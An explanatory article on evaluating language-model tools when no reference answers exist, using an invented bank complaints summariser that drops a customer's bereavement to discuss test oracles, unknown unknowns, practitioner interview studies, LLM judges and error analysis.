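# Testing AI systems for failures nobody anticipated, when there are no reference answers

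## What does it mean to test an AI system without reference answers?

Testing an AI system without reference answers means checking its outputs without comparing them to outputs that people have already agreed are correct. Banks, hospitals, insurers and law firms now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to write summaries, advice and letters, and most of this work has no reference answers.

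In an invented example, a bank uses a language model, the complaints summariser, to process all 40,000 customer complaint files it handles each year. For each file, the model writes a one-page summary for the member of staff who decides the complaint. Real banks use similar tools. NatWest Group says AI tools in its retail business have saved more than 70,000 hours through automated call summaries and simplified complaint responses.

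One file concerns an overdraft charge. In the middle of a long letter about dates and amounts, the customer mentions that she missed the bank's notice in the weeks after her husband died. The summary correctly gives the charge, the dates, the amount and the refund she wants, but leaves out her husband's death. The handler works from the summary and sends the standard reply. The team that built the tool had not listed "omits that the customer is bereaved" as a possible failure.

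The omission matters because the death changes how the bank ought to treat her. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of UK banks, and its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists bereavement, along with job loss and relationship breakdown, as a life event that raises a customer's risk of harm. Under the guidance, staff should follow up if a customer briefly mentions something of this kind. "Should" here means that a firm need not take any particular step, though it must treat customers fairly. In one of the FCA's case studies, which involved no software, a customer wrote to a debt management firm about a cancer diagnosis and a lower income. A member of staff received the letter but took no action, and the firm went on collecting unaffordable payments for six months. In a later review of how banks handle bereavement, the FCA found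 staff who failed to check or respond to needs already recorded on a customer's profile. A summariser that leaves out the remark makes the same failure more likely, because the handler has no reason to go back to the letter.

### The test oracle problem

In ordinary software testing, a tester chooses an input, works out the expected output, runs the program and compares the two. An interest calculator that receives £1,000 at 5% for one year should return £1,050, so the test fails if it returns £1,005. A *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether an output is right. Here, the oracle is the expected figure plus the comparison. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, notes that a test is "only as good as its oracle."

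Elaine Weyuker's classic 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs describes two kinds: those for which no oracle exists, and those whose correct output could be determined in theory but not with a practical amount of effort. Much scientific software is non-testable in this sense because people write it to find answers they don't have. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense illustrates her point with the cosine function. A program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong, because cosine values lie between −1 and 1.

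In 2015 Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed the field and set out definitions that help to show what the cosine check can and cannot do. They treat an oracle D as a function that returns true (acceptable) or false for a piece of observed behaviour *a*. Against it they set a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right verdict and which, they add, nobody can know in any but the most trivial cases. Two properties follow:

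- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a): the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

The range check on the cosine is complete, because it never rejects a correct value. But it is not sound, because it would also accept 0.5, which is wrong. An oracle that detects only some errors is called a *partial oracle*. Most automatic checks for generated text are partial oracles, including metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs. A pass from a partial oracle means only that the output lacks the errors that the oracle can detect.

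Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. Of these, 317 concerned oracles from formal specifications, and 245 concerned oracles derived from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which catch obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge. The complaints summariser falls into this last category, because there is no formal specification of a good summary and the program does not crash when it leaves out a death.

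A language model can now also write an oracle or act as one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* warns that two checks can look identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other only a model's guess. A bank that asks a model to draft its checks for summaries needs to know whether each check comes from a specification or a guess.

### Why the reference answer is missing

Testers give several different reasons for having no reference answers, and the reasons call for different remedies.

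The most obvious reason to test without reference answers is the labour of writing them. Suppose an experienced complaints handler needs half an hour to read a file and write a model summary. Writing 500 summaries would take 250 hours, which a large bank can pay for. Writing them for all 40,000 complaints in a year would take 20,000 hours, and the bank bought the tool to save that kind of labour. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in *IEEE Computer*, points out another reason. Developers of older machine-learning systems had to collect large sets of labelled examples for training, and could use labelled examples for testing too. A firm that takes a ready-made language model skips the collecting, so it usually has no labelled data to test with.

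Other tasks have too many right answers for a set of references to cover. One good summary of the overdraft file might be chronological, while another starts with the refund the customer wants and works backwards. The two may share hardly a sentence. If the bank uses the chronological summary as its reference and requires a close match, it will reject the other one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle incomplete when it rejects correct answers like this. Even if the bank pays for ten reference summaries, they may not cover all the good ones.

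In some cases, competent people disagree about what the output should be. Suppose a customer disputing a card payment mentions that his father died four years ago. One experienced handler wants this in the summary, because the estate may still be unsettled and the account may be part of it. Her equally experienced colleague leaves it out as private and irrelevant. A firm can settle such a disagreement by policy, but a tester can't apply a standard the firm hasn't set. The FCA's review of banks found "a lack of clarity" about what firms consider good and poor outcomes, though that finding concerned the banks' internal reporting on bereavement and power-of-attorney cases, not software. Barr and colleagues allow that there may be no further fact behind the experts' verdicts, in which case correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment".

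Lastly, correctness may depend on something that has not happened yet. Suppose the bank also has the summariser flag the fact most likely to decide each complaint. *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, from Which?, explains that a customer who is unhappy with the bank's decision can take the case to the independent Financial Ombudsman Service, normally after going through the bank's own procedure. The ombudsman may then decide the case on a fact that the summary did not flag. Nobody could have supplied the reference answer when the tool wrote the summary, and the answers that arrive later cover only customers who went to the ombudsman.

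Spending more money helps only when reference answers are missing because they cost too much to produce. When many answers are acceptable, a list of criteria (a rubric) works better than a single reference answer. When experts disagree, the firm has to choose a standard or record the disagreement. When the correct answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet, testing before release cannot establish whether the system is right.

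### Known failures, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A *failure type* is a class of faulty outputs that share a description. The team behind the complaints summariser has seen it misstate refund amounts, so "wrong amount" is a known failure, and the team checks for it. How the tool handles scanned handwriting is a known unknown, because somebody has thought to ask but nobody knows the answer. A week of testing may resolve it. The dropped bereavement is an unknown unknown, because no one had listed it or was looking for it.

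The phrase "unknown unknown" has an older and narrower meaning in machine learning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) follows Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in sorting a model's errors by its confidence. A known unknown is an error the model makes with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it makes with high confidence. The paper's example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour alone separates the two groups, the classifier may learn to go by colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

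A failure can easily fit one meaning but not the other. A wrong refund amount that the model produces with high confidence is an unknown unknown in the older sense, even though it is first on the team's list. The older sense also fits a summariser badly, because it requires a label and a confidence score for each case, and a sentence that the model never wrote has neither. Lakkaraju and colleagues also assume that an oracle can supply the true label for any case they query, for a price, and they use those labels to guide a search for more confident errors. The team has no such oracle for complaint summaries.

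More recent work on generated text tends to use the wider meaning. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) is about the chance that a system will fail in a way that testing has not yet found. From here on, "unknown unknown" means an unlisted failure type unless otherwise noted.

This meaning is also loose, because whether a failure counts as new depends on how finely the team describes failures. The bank's list probably included "leaves out a relevant fact" from the first day, so at that level omitting the bereavement was not a new failure. It was new only at the level of "leaves out that the customer is bereaved", which was not on the list. In the 2026 paper, a language model grouped failures by a criterion based on mitigation, and the final list had 451 categories. A coarser criterion would have produced fewer categories, and fewer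 of them would have been surprising. Grouping failures by remedy makes sense for a bank too, because a general instruction to include relevant facts had not prevented the omission, while an instruction to report any mention of a death might.

A British bank arguably should have anticipated bereavement, because the FCA's published guidance has covered it since 2021. But that guidance is about how firms and their staff treat customers, and the people who build a summariser may never have read it. Copying the FCA's whole table of vulnerable circumstances into the test plan would have caught this omission, though the plan could still have missed others, since the FCA states that the table is not exhaustive.

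### Judging an output and knowing where to look

Testers without reference answers face two separate problems. One is deciding whether a given output is acceptable. The other is knowing which inputs to try and which features of the outputs to examine. Barr and colleagues make a related distinction for conventional software. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and had made many significant advances, but none of those advances helped anyone check the outputs. Similarly, better ways of checking outputs may not help testers decide where to look.

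A test suite can expose a failure only if some input triggers it and some criterion covers it. Suppose the bank picks 300 past files at random and checks each summary against six criteria: the right amount, the right dates, the right product, the remedy the customer wants, no invented facts, and a length under one page. Suppose also that all 1,800 verdicts are correct. If one file in 200 mentions a recent death in passing and the tool drops half of these mentions, it produces about 100 faulty summaries a year. The sample would contain one or two such mentions, or possibly none. Even if the tool dropped one of them, the summary could correctly pass all six checks, because none of the criteria covers leaving out a death.

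A catch-all criterion, "includes everything relevant", brings the omission within the scope of the test, but the reviewer then has to work out where to look because the test plan doesn't specify it. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing, and one who reads the whole file still has to recognise that half a sentence about a husband's death is relevant to a dispute over a charge.

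Published lists of failure types have the same limit. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports 1,049 findings of faulty output from AI meeting assistants, sorted into eight types. The most common, at 27.3%, is an overconfident paraphrase of ambiguous wording. Others include remarks credited to the wrong speaker (16.0%) and decisions made to sound more final than they were (13.4%). Only one finding fitted none of the eight types, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the types came from clustering those same findings. The study set out to find unsupported statements, so all eight types concern unsupported content and none is a plain omission. A bank that used them as a checklist for the complaints summariser could apply every one correctly and still pass the summary that left out the death.

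Once a handler reads the original letter and reports the gap, the team can write a criterion for bereavement, add files that mention one, and catch omissions of the same type whenever it runs the suite. But the handler found the gap by chance, because nothing in the test plan gave anyone a reason to open the letter.

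## How do firms test such systems today?

Firms mostly have people read outputs and decide whether they look right. They also use feedback from users, reviews by specialists and some automatic scoring, but in surveys and interview studies since 2022, some form of human judgement has consistently ranked at or near the top of the methods used.

### Vibe checks, experts and automatic tests

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, is an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models, including tools for clinical notes, legal research and police work. The interviews took place between February and May 2025. Most participants buy access to an existing model, as a bank usually would, instead of training their own.

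Twelve of the 19 participants described starting with a *vibe check*, in which someone tries a few inputs, reads the outputs and forms an impression. One participant called these checks "irreplaceable". Most had trouble explaining what they did, and only three could describe it at all clearly. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and entered a mark in a large spreadsheet. The spreadsheet kept the comparison orderly, but each mark was still one person's impression. A data scientist who worked on summaries for law enforcement used vibe checks to decide what to look for, then generated many more samples with different prompts, models and settings for users to rate.

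For the complaints summariser, a vibe check might mean that a developer reads 20 summaries. She would quickly notice clumsy wording or a missing refund figure. She would notice that a summary had left out a bereavement only if she also read the letters and one of them mentioned a death. If one file in 200 mentions a death, there is about a 90% chance that none of her 20 will.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes similar habits among five practitioners whose products included banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two entering about 100 queries and reading the logs, and settled on that version of the prompt if the results looked good. Another team wanted its representatives to review outputs but could manage this only about once a month. Test cases were often just a list in a shared document. Colleagues,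 testers and early users kept finding cases that nobody had anticipated during design, which Lee and Kahng call "unknown unknowns". The team would then add a rule to the prompt and try again.

Fifteen of van der Maden and colleagues' participants worked with domain experts. Lawyers checked legal accuracy, for example, and interior designers scored the output of a retail product. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, often with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down button. The participant who worked on legal research found these buttons of little use, because a legal answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the team can't tell which from a thumbs-down. At the bank, a handler who had read only the summary of the overdraft complaint would also have no reason to press thumbs-down, even if the summary was faulty.

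Thirteen of the 19 ran automatic tests. Some used older scores that measure how closely an output's wording matches a reference text, which still requires someone to write the references. None ran the large public test suites for language models on their own product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Only three used an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess another system's outputs. Another participant had considered LLM judges and rejected them as a black box.

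### Where the test inputs come from

A larger exercise in Singapore gives more detail on test data. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were only in beta or limited to a small group of users. Fifteen used a language model to summarise, and twelve kept a human in the loop. The applications included a tool at Standard Chartered that drafts client emails for wealth managers, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and an airport's chatbot.

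The foundation's report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* (2025), sorts the testers' inputs into four kinds:

| Source of inputs | What the tester does | Applications (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Imagines unusual situations and generates inputs to match, usually with software | 10 |
| Use-case data | Uses past, live or synthetic records that belong to this one application | 9 |
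| Red-teaming | Deliberately tries to make the system fail or disclose something | 7 |
| Benchmarks | Runs a standard set of prompts with set answers or criteria | 5 |

The counts add up to 31, so testers often combined sources. The report's chart labels the last bar "Classification or Recommendation", apparently by mistake, since the text beside it describes benchmarks. Testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content or poor security, but they needed other sources to test accuracy on a firm's own documents. A bank that wants to test its summaries has the same problem, because no public benchmark contains its complaint files.

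Thirteen of the 17 named finding or generating suitable test data as a major challenge, and no other difficulty came up more than five times. Old records needed new annotations before testers could use them, and sometimes personal details had to be removed too. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, though two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many of the engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and the foundation says much of that time went into deciding what to test and how.

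Developers at Microsoft had reported the same shortage a year earlier. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people there and surveyed others about building products on language models. In the survey, 42.1% agreed that their test cases depend heavily on synthetic data, often written by a language model, because they have limited access to real data. Privacy is part of the reason for the limited access. One interviewee said the team could not look at commercial customers' data at all, so they could not see how people were using the product or what was going wrong.

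Invented test cases can miss failures that nobody has listed. A bank has plenty of real complaints, but confidentiality rules may stop the people who build the summariser from reading them. If they use invented complaints instead, a letter will mention a husband's death in passing only if the writer, or the model that generates the letter, happens to include it. Some participants told van der Maden and colleagues that they found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", in which everything goes as intended.

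IMDA and the foundation did not ask for access to the pilot's test results, so their report describes what testers did but not how well it worked. A bank cannot learn from it whether testers found more faults with simulation than with past records, or whether they found many with either.

Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, may eventually fill some of this gap. According to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), IMDA and the foundation opened it in July 2025 for applications that are live or about to go live, and each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* lists several case studies, including ones on a recruitment application, a supermarket group's chatbot and a career-guidance chatbot. Case studies like these can show how a tester approached one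 application, but comparing methods would require running several on the same outputs and counting what each one found.

Singapore is also starting to accredit testing firms because, according to the foundation, there is no clear definition of a qualified AI tester (The Straits Times, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told the paper that many testers may simply run public benchmark data or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He sells customised testing, so he has an interest in that view, but the pilot also found that benchmarks don't cover context-specific accuracy, which supports part of it.

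### Who decides whether an output passes

The 17 applications in the pilot used human review and LLM judges almost equally often. The report's text gives 14 uses of LLM judges and 13 of human review, while its table reverses the two figures. Either way, at least ten applications must have used both. Rule-based checks, such as whether an extracted date matches a known format, were the next most common, with nine uses in the table and ten in the text.

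Human checking led by a wider margin in a newer survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which covers AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own. In it, 74% of respondents relied on human checking, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules, and 39% combined LLM judges with human checking. In the survey's case studies, every team that used an LLM judge also had people check outputs. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and the team sent low-confidence responses to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

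That random sample would matter a great deal for the complaints summariser, because a judge with no criterion for bereavement could pass the overdraft summary with high confidence. Nobody would then check the summary against the letter unless it was in the sample.

Teams that use LLM judges don't necessarily trust them. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 50.6% had adopted LLM judges, yet 65.6% agreed that such evaluations are unreliable and often need several attempts to establish whether a problem is real. Some interviewees called the judges "flaky" because they gave different verdicts on similar responses. Their teams still found it worthwhile to have the judge evaluate responses first and a person confirm the verdict.

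Many teams had not settled what counts as a good output. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees said the hardest part was answering "What is a bug?", a question that had led to many arguments. In van der Maden and colleagues' study, ten participants had trouble agreeing with coworkers on what the evaluation was for, and thirteen had trouble defining what to measure and what score would be good enough. Thirteen struggled to choose a method, and ten met practical obstacles, such as a shortage of experts or a system that worked only two times in five.

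### The results-actionability gap

The fifth challenge that van der Maden and colleagues identify, the *results-actionability gap*, affected 17 of the 19, more than any other. A team with this problem collects evaluation results but can't work out from them what to change.

The clearest example comes from a participant who worked on governance for case-management software. She held a meeting to agree on what to measure and discovered that designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. They settled on *groundedness*, meaning how far an answer rests on the documents the customer supplied. She said they chose it because it was the option people "were rejecting the least". She then asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer was that they would monitor for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores,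 nobody replied.

Suppose the complaints summariser scores 0.5. The number might mean that half the statements in a typical summary lack support in the file, or that half the summaries contain some unsupported statement. Its meaning also depends on what counts as support. The AI Verify Foundation's report warns that a similar measure, faithfulness, can mean either that the source backs up a statement or merely that the source doesn't contradict it. If a summary says the customer has banked there for many years and the file doesn't mention this, the statement fails on the first definition and passes on the second.

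Even with the definition settled, the score doesn't show what went wrong. The scanning software may have garbled the letter, or the system may have fetched the wrong attachment. The prompt may encourage the model to fill gaps, or the model may invent details whatever the prompt says. These faults all lower the same score, but each needs a different repair. One participant told the researchers that the problem may lie in a combination of six components, so a team has to build a separate set of tests to find the cause.

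People's comments can be just as hard to use. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, although the developers had not. They accepted that she was right, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Findings can also arrive too late. One participant described teams that hear about a problem just before launch, release the product anyway and never return to it.

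Groundedness also cannot show the bank that a summary has left something out, and better diagnosis would not fix this. A reviewer or an LLM judge scores groundedness by checking whether the file supports each statement in the summary. The summary of the overdraft complaint would therefore score 1.0 despite its omission.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three habits, drawn from the more successful teams and from earlier research:

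- Before building a component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust.
- Keep a running record of failures, with experts explaining why an output is wrong as well as marking it wrong.
- Change one thing at a time and measure the effect before changing the next.

These practices are sensible, but the researchers did not test them, and the evidence that they help comes from participants' own accounts. One team, for instance, reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation records.

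For the bank, the second habit would mean replacing a bare score with a note such as "leaves out that the customer is bereaved; the death is mentioned halfway through the letter". A developer could then check the *trace*, the full record of one run, to see whether that passage ever reached the model. If it did, the fault is in the prompt or the model, not the scanning. The AI Verify Foundation's report similarly recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. In four of the 17 pilot cases, the lack of detailed traces made that difficult.

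### Should firms outgrow reading outputs by hand?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal reading is a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support it instead of trying to replace it. They say earlier work, by contrast, treats reliance on manual checking as a problem to solve or a temporary phase until better measures exist.

Their two main examples don't fit that description equally well. The older one, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), draws on interviews with 18 people working on text generation and a survey of 61. Most were researchers, and the study came out before ChatGPT. In the survey, 77% said they always or often read generated texts by hand, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and picking the version that seemed better overall. Seventy-one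 percent agreed that inspection by practitioners is a reliable way to assess a system, compared with 50% for automatic metrics.

Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the phrase "in-between phase" to Zhou and colleagues. In Zhou and colleagues' paper, one interviewee used it to describe people running every automatic metric they could find, not manual reading. Zhou and colleagues complain that researchers rarely say how they did their manual reading, and want it documented. They also worry that trust in automatic metrics may crowd out other approaches.

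Nahar and colleagues come closer to the view that firms should move away from manual testing. They list it among the challenges, describing it as common but "labor-intensive and inefficient", and recommend automating more of the work. But they also found that teams needed people to check the LLM judges, and one interviewee thought full automation was impossible because the task "requires us to keep our brain on".

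Van der Maden and colleagues also misreport two figures from the original paper, making both look worse. They write that teams at Microsoft spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, but 36.3% is the share who agreed that such mechanisms are lacking or inconsistent.

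The best argument for automating is the volume of work. If checking one summary against its file takes ten minutes, checking all 40,000 takes more than 6,600 hours a year. The AI Verify Foundation's report states that human-only evaluation will not scale, although it also calls for experts to be involved at every stage. In *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, a page from Singapore's Economic Development Board, a speaker for the pilot says a human touch is still needed "for now", which suggests he expects the need to shrink.

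Van der Maden and colleagues give four reasons why it might not:

- Firms use general-purpose models for particular jobs that the makers of those models did not test for.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and there is often no agreed right answer.
- Familiar scores neither track what users experience nor tell a team what to fix.
- New evaluation tools take longer to learn than busy teams think they are worth.

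The second reason will last the longest because it comes from the task itself. Experienced handlers will still disagree about some summaries, however good the software becomes. The fourth reason could disappear as soon as somebody builds an easier tool.

The three studies are good evidence that hand-reading is common among researchers, inside a large software company and in smaller firms. They can't show whether it is indispensable or whether good alternatives simply hadn't arrived by May 2025, when the last interviews ended, because it would be just as common in either case. All three rely on what people said they did, and Nahar and colleagues say they did not rigorously evaluate how well the teams' solutions work. They emailed 12,878 people at a single company and received 332 responses, only 182 of them about language models. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited partly through professional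 networks and acknowledge that they may have missed teams that gave up on formal evaluation.

The two sides are also partly discussing different tasks. The bank can try to automate a check once it has written the criterion, but somebody first has to notice that the criterion is missing. The data scientist who worked on police summaries read them informally to find out what the later, structured test should check. Firms can read some summaries for this purpose even if reading every one by hand would cost too much.

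## How do people find failures by hand?

The best-documented way to read outputs for new failures is *error analysis*. People read a sample of traces, write down whatever is wrong in their own words, and only then sort their notes into failure types. Its best-known teachers, the consultant Hamel Husain and the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, run a course on evaluating AI products. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), they say they adapted the note-taking from qualitative research.

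Qualitative researchers use the same steps on interview transcripts. In *open coding* they describe each passage briefly in their own words, and in *axial coding* they group the descriptions into categories. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) labelled individual sentences, grouped the labels into themes for each participant, and then merged the themes across participants. In van der Maden and colleagues' interview study, two researchers coded three interviews separately and compared their labels before agreeing on a shared list. Husain and Shankar prefer to have one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", do the reading. This keeps the notes consistent, but nobody corrects for what that expert tends to overlook.

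### From traces to failure types

The bank first chooses which summaries to read. A random sample lets it estimate how common each fault is among all 40,000, but includes few cases from small groups of customers. If 2% of complaints come from people who used an interpreter, a random sample of 500 files will include about ten of their complaints, so the bank may draw another 40 from that group. It can also pick files where something has already gone wrong, such as a handler rewriting the summary or the customer complaining again. These should yield more faults per hour of reading, but they include only problems that somebody noticed, so the overdraft file would be picked only if the widow wrote back. When estimating how common a fault is, the bank should leave out these extra files.

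The reader then reads each trace in full, with the customer's letter beside the summary. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) recommends building a simple viewer that shows everything on one screen, because having to search several systems discourages careful checking.

She writes a free-form note on each trace. Her note on the overdraft file might be "Husband died, mentioned halfway through letter. Not in summary. Handler will send standard reply." Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in a trace, because early faults often cause later ones. If the scanning software garbles page two, the summary may give both a wrong date and a wrong refund, and two notes would describe one problem. But a reader who stops at the wrong refund may never notice that the summary omits the death. Husain and Shankar also allow readers to note every independent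 failure, which suits the bank better.

Next, she groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. A language model can propose the groups, but a person should still assign the notes to them. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT proposed categories for a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool". Assigning notes by hand exposes such gaps, because some notes fit none of the groups.

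She stops when new traces no longer add failure types or change existing ones, a point that qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025) records advice to look at 100 or more traces, since 10 to 15 would not be enough. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, also suggest 100. A person first annotates at least 30 traces without the help of an AI agent, because the agent's early guesses can bias the person's judgment. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, which the person accepts or rejects.

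The agent makes the stopping rule harder to apply. It looks for cases that resemble failures the reader has already described, so a long run without a new type of failure may only reflect how the agent searches. The bank can avoid this by judging saturation on traces that were not picked for their resemblance to a known failure.

Husain's fullest example is Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental industry. The team put each conversation in a row of a spreadsheet and wrote notes on anything undesirable. A language model turned the notes into a list of failure types, which the team used to label each row and count how often each type occurred. Three types accounted for over 60% of the problems: poor conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant had succeeded only 33% of the time on requests involving dates, such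 as a tour "two weeks from now". After the team categorized the date errors and wrote tests for them, the success rate rose to 95%.

Husain chose this example himself and teaches the method, and no second team tried another approach on the same assistant. Still, the team learned from the notes what to repair, which most of van der Maden and colleagues' participants could not learn from the scores they collected. The work also takes a lot of time. In *faqs about ai evals*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Husain as saying that error analysis and evaluation together take 60–80% of development time.

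### Why the notes come before the categories

In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing a rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake. Husain also says that starting from common measures such as "hallucination" or "toxicity" often misses faults specific to one product.

Suppose the bank instead gives its readers a form with a box for each kind of fault it expects. A reader who spots the missing death finds no box for it, so she may leave it unrecorded or tick "incomplete". That box is also ticked for 20 other summaries that lack an account number or a branch name, so nobody learns that the tool leaves out deaths. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives a similar example from software. Users keep complaining of "lag", a model files their comments under "performance issues", and the team never finds out how many people are waiting for slow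 responses.

Long lists of criteria can also confuse the people who apply them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate chatbot answers, evaluators confused correctness with depth or with how up to date an answer was. Some gave a good score but wrote a negative comment beside it, so anyone who only added up the scores would have missed their objections.

These are reasons to expect open notes to reveal more, but Husain and Shankar argue from experience and don't measure how much more. A proper test would give the same outputs to two groups of readers, one with a form and one with blank paper, and count the new failure types each group found.

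### Reading 500 summaries

Suppose the bank reads 500 summaries drawn at random. At ten minutes each, this takes about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one handler. The bank would do well to share the work out, because tired annotators can miss up to half of the defects, according to *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide. The readers find 60 faulty summaries with one fault each, and they group the faults into 18 types:

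| Failure type | Faulty summaries |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 14 |
| Wrong date | 9 |
| Leaves out the remedy the customer wants | 7 |
| Eight other types, seen two to five times each | 23 |
| Seven other types, seen once each | 7 |

If 12% of the sample is faulty, the tool produces roughly 4,800 faulty summaries a year. Half of the faults belong to the three most common types, so a team that wants to reduce the total will start with those. But the count doesn't measure harm. One of the seven types seen once might be "leaves out that the customer is bereaved", which would matter more than most of the wrong dates.

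Seeing a failure once also gives only a rough idea of how common it is. One case in 500 suggests 80 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 440. The bank therefore can't rank the seven by frequency, but it can rank them by harm and look for more cases of the worst. To find more bereavement cases, it could search the letters for words such as "died", "funeral" and "widow". If one file in 200 mentions a recent death, a year's complaints include about 200 such files, and reading 50 of them would show whether the omission was a fluke.

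Suppose that each successive hundred summaries added 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 new types of failure. A team that stopped after the first hundred would have found only eight of the 18. The seven types seen only once suggest that others remain unseen, even though the falling numbers look like saturation. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate how much is missing.

The bereavement example shows how much finding a failure depends on luck. If the tool drops half of the mentions of bereavement, one summary in 400 has this fault. A random sample of 100 summaries has a 22% chance of containing at least one with the fault. The full exercise's sample of 500 has a 71% chance, so even readers who catch every fault they see would miss this one about three times in ten.

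### Exploratory sessions

People can also make up inputs and see what the system does with them. In an exploratory session, a few experts work for a fixed time towards a stated aim, and each output helps them decide what to try next. The three developers in Lee and Kahng's interviews who tried out queries together did something similar, though they described no particular aim.

At the bank, two complaints handlers and a developer might set aside 90 minutes to find out which important facts the summariser leaves out when the complaint is about something else. They write a letter about a charge that mentions a death in the fourth paragraph. If the summary omits the death, they try moving it to the first sentence, then replacing it with a cancer diagnosis, then mentioning it less directly, as in "since I lost John". They keep every letter and summary. After 40 letters, they may know that the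 tool includes a death mentioned in the opening lines but omits one mentioned in the middle. They would have to read about 8,000 random files to find 40 real mentions of a recent death.

The bank can hold such a session before the tool has any users, when there are no logs to read. But a session can't show how often a fault occurs in real use, because the experts chose the inputs. They may also write tidier letters than angry or grieving customers do. A session with a narrow aim can also miss faults elsewhere. For example, experts who only type letters won't find out what the tool does with a bad scan. Other sessions could target the kinds of input that Lee and Kahng's interviewees tested, including irrelevant requests, abusive messages and subjects that a client had forbidden, such as a competitor's products.

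Lee and Kahng also ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of what people find when they invent inputs. Sixteen university students in South Korea wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments, with up to ten minutes for each of two versions of the task. In one version, they thought up test comments themselves. In the other, software proposed difficult comments and, when the model got one wrong, generated similar ones. When the students worked unaided, 23 of 86 test comments (27%) exposed a failure, compared with 93 of 179 (52%) when they used the software. The comments in the software version also covered slightly more of the researchers' 24 categories, 13.8 on average against 11.7.

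The students could judge a short comment at a glance. It is harder to spot what is missing from a summary of a long letter, so the bank's staff might do worse. The experiment also counted failures, many of which may have been of the same type.

### Paying people to beat the machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search for failures into a paid game. The models being tested classified web pages so that advertisers could avoid hate speech and adult content. Less than 0.1% of pages contained hate speech, so checking pages at random was impractical. By the paper's estimate, if a model classified 95% of pages in each class correctly, a checker would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the model had classified as harmless.

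The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages that the model would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for human judges and could not tell how they were doing. The researchers then showed them the model's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the model had flagged, which were easy to find but of little interest. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong.

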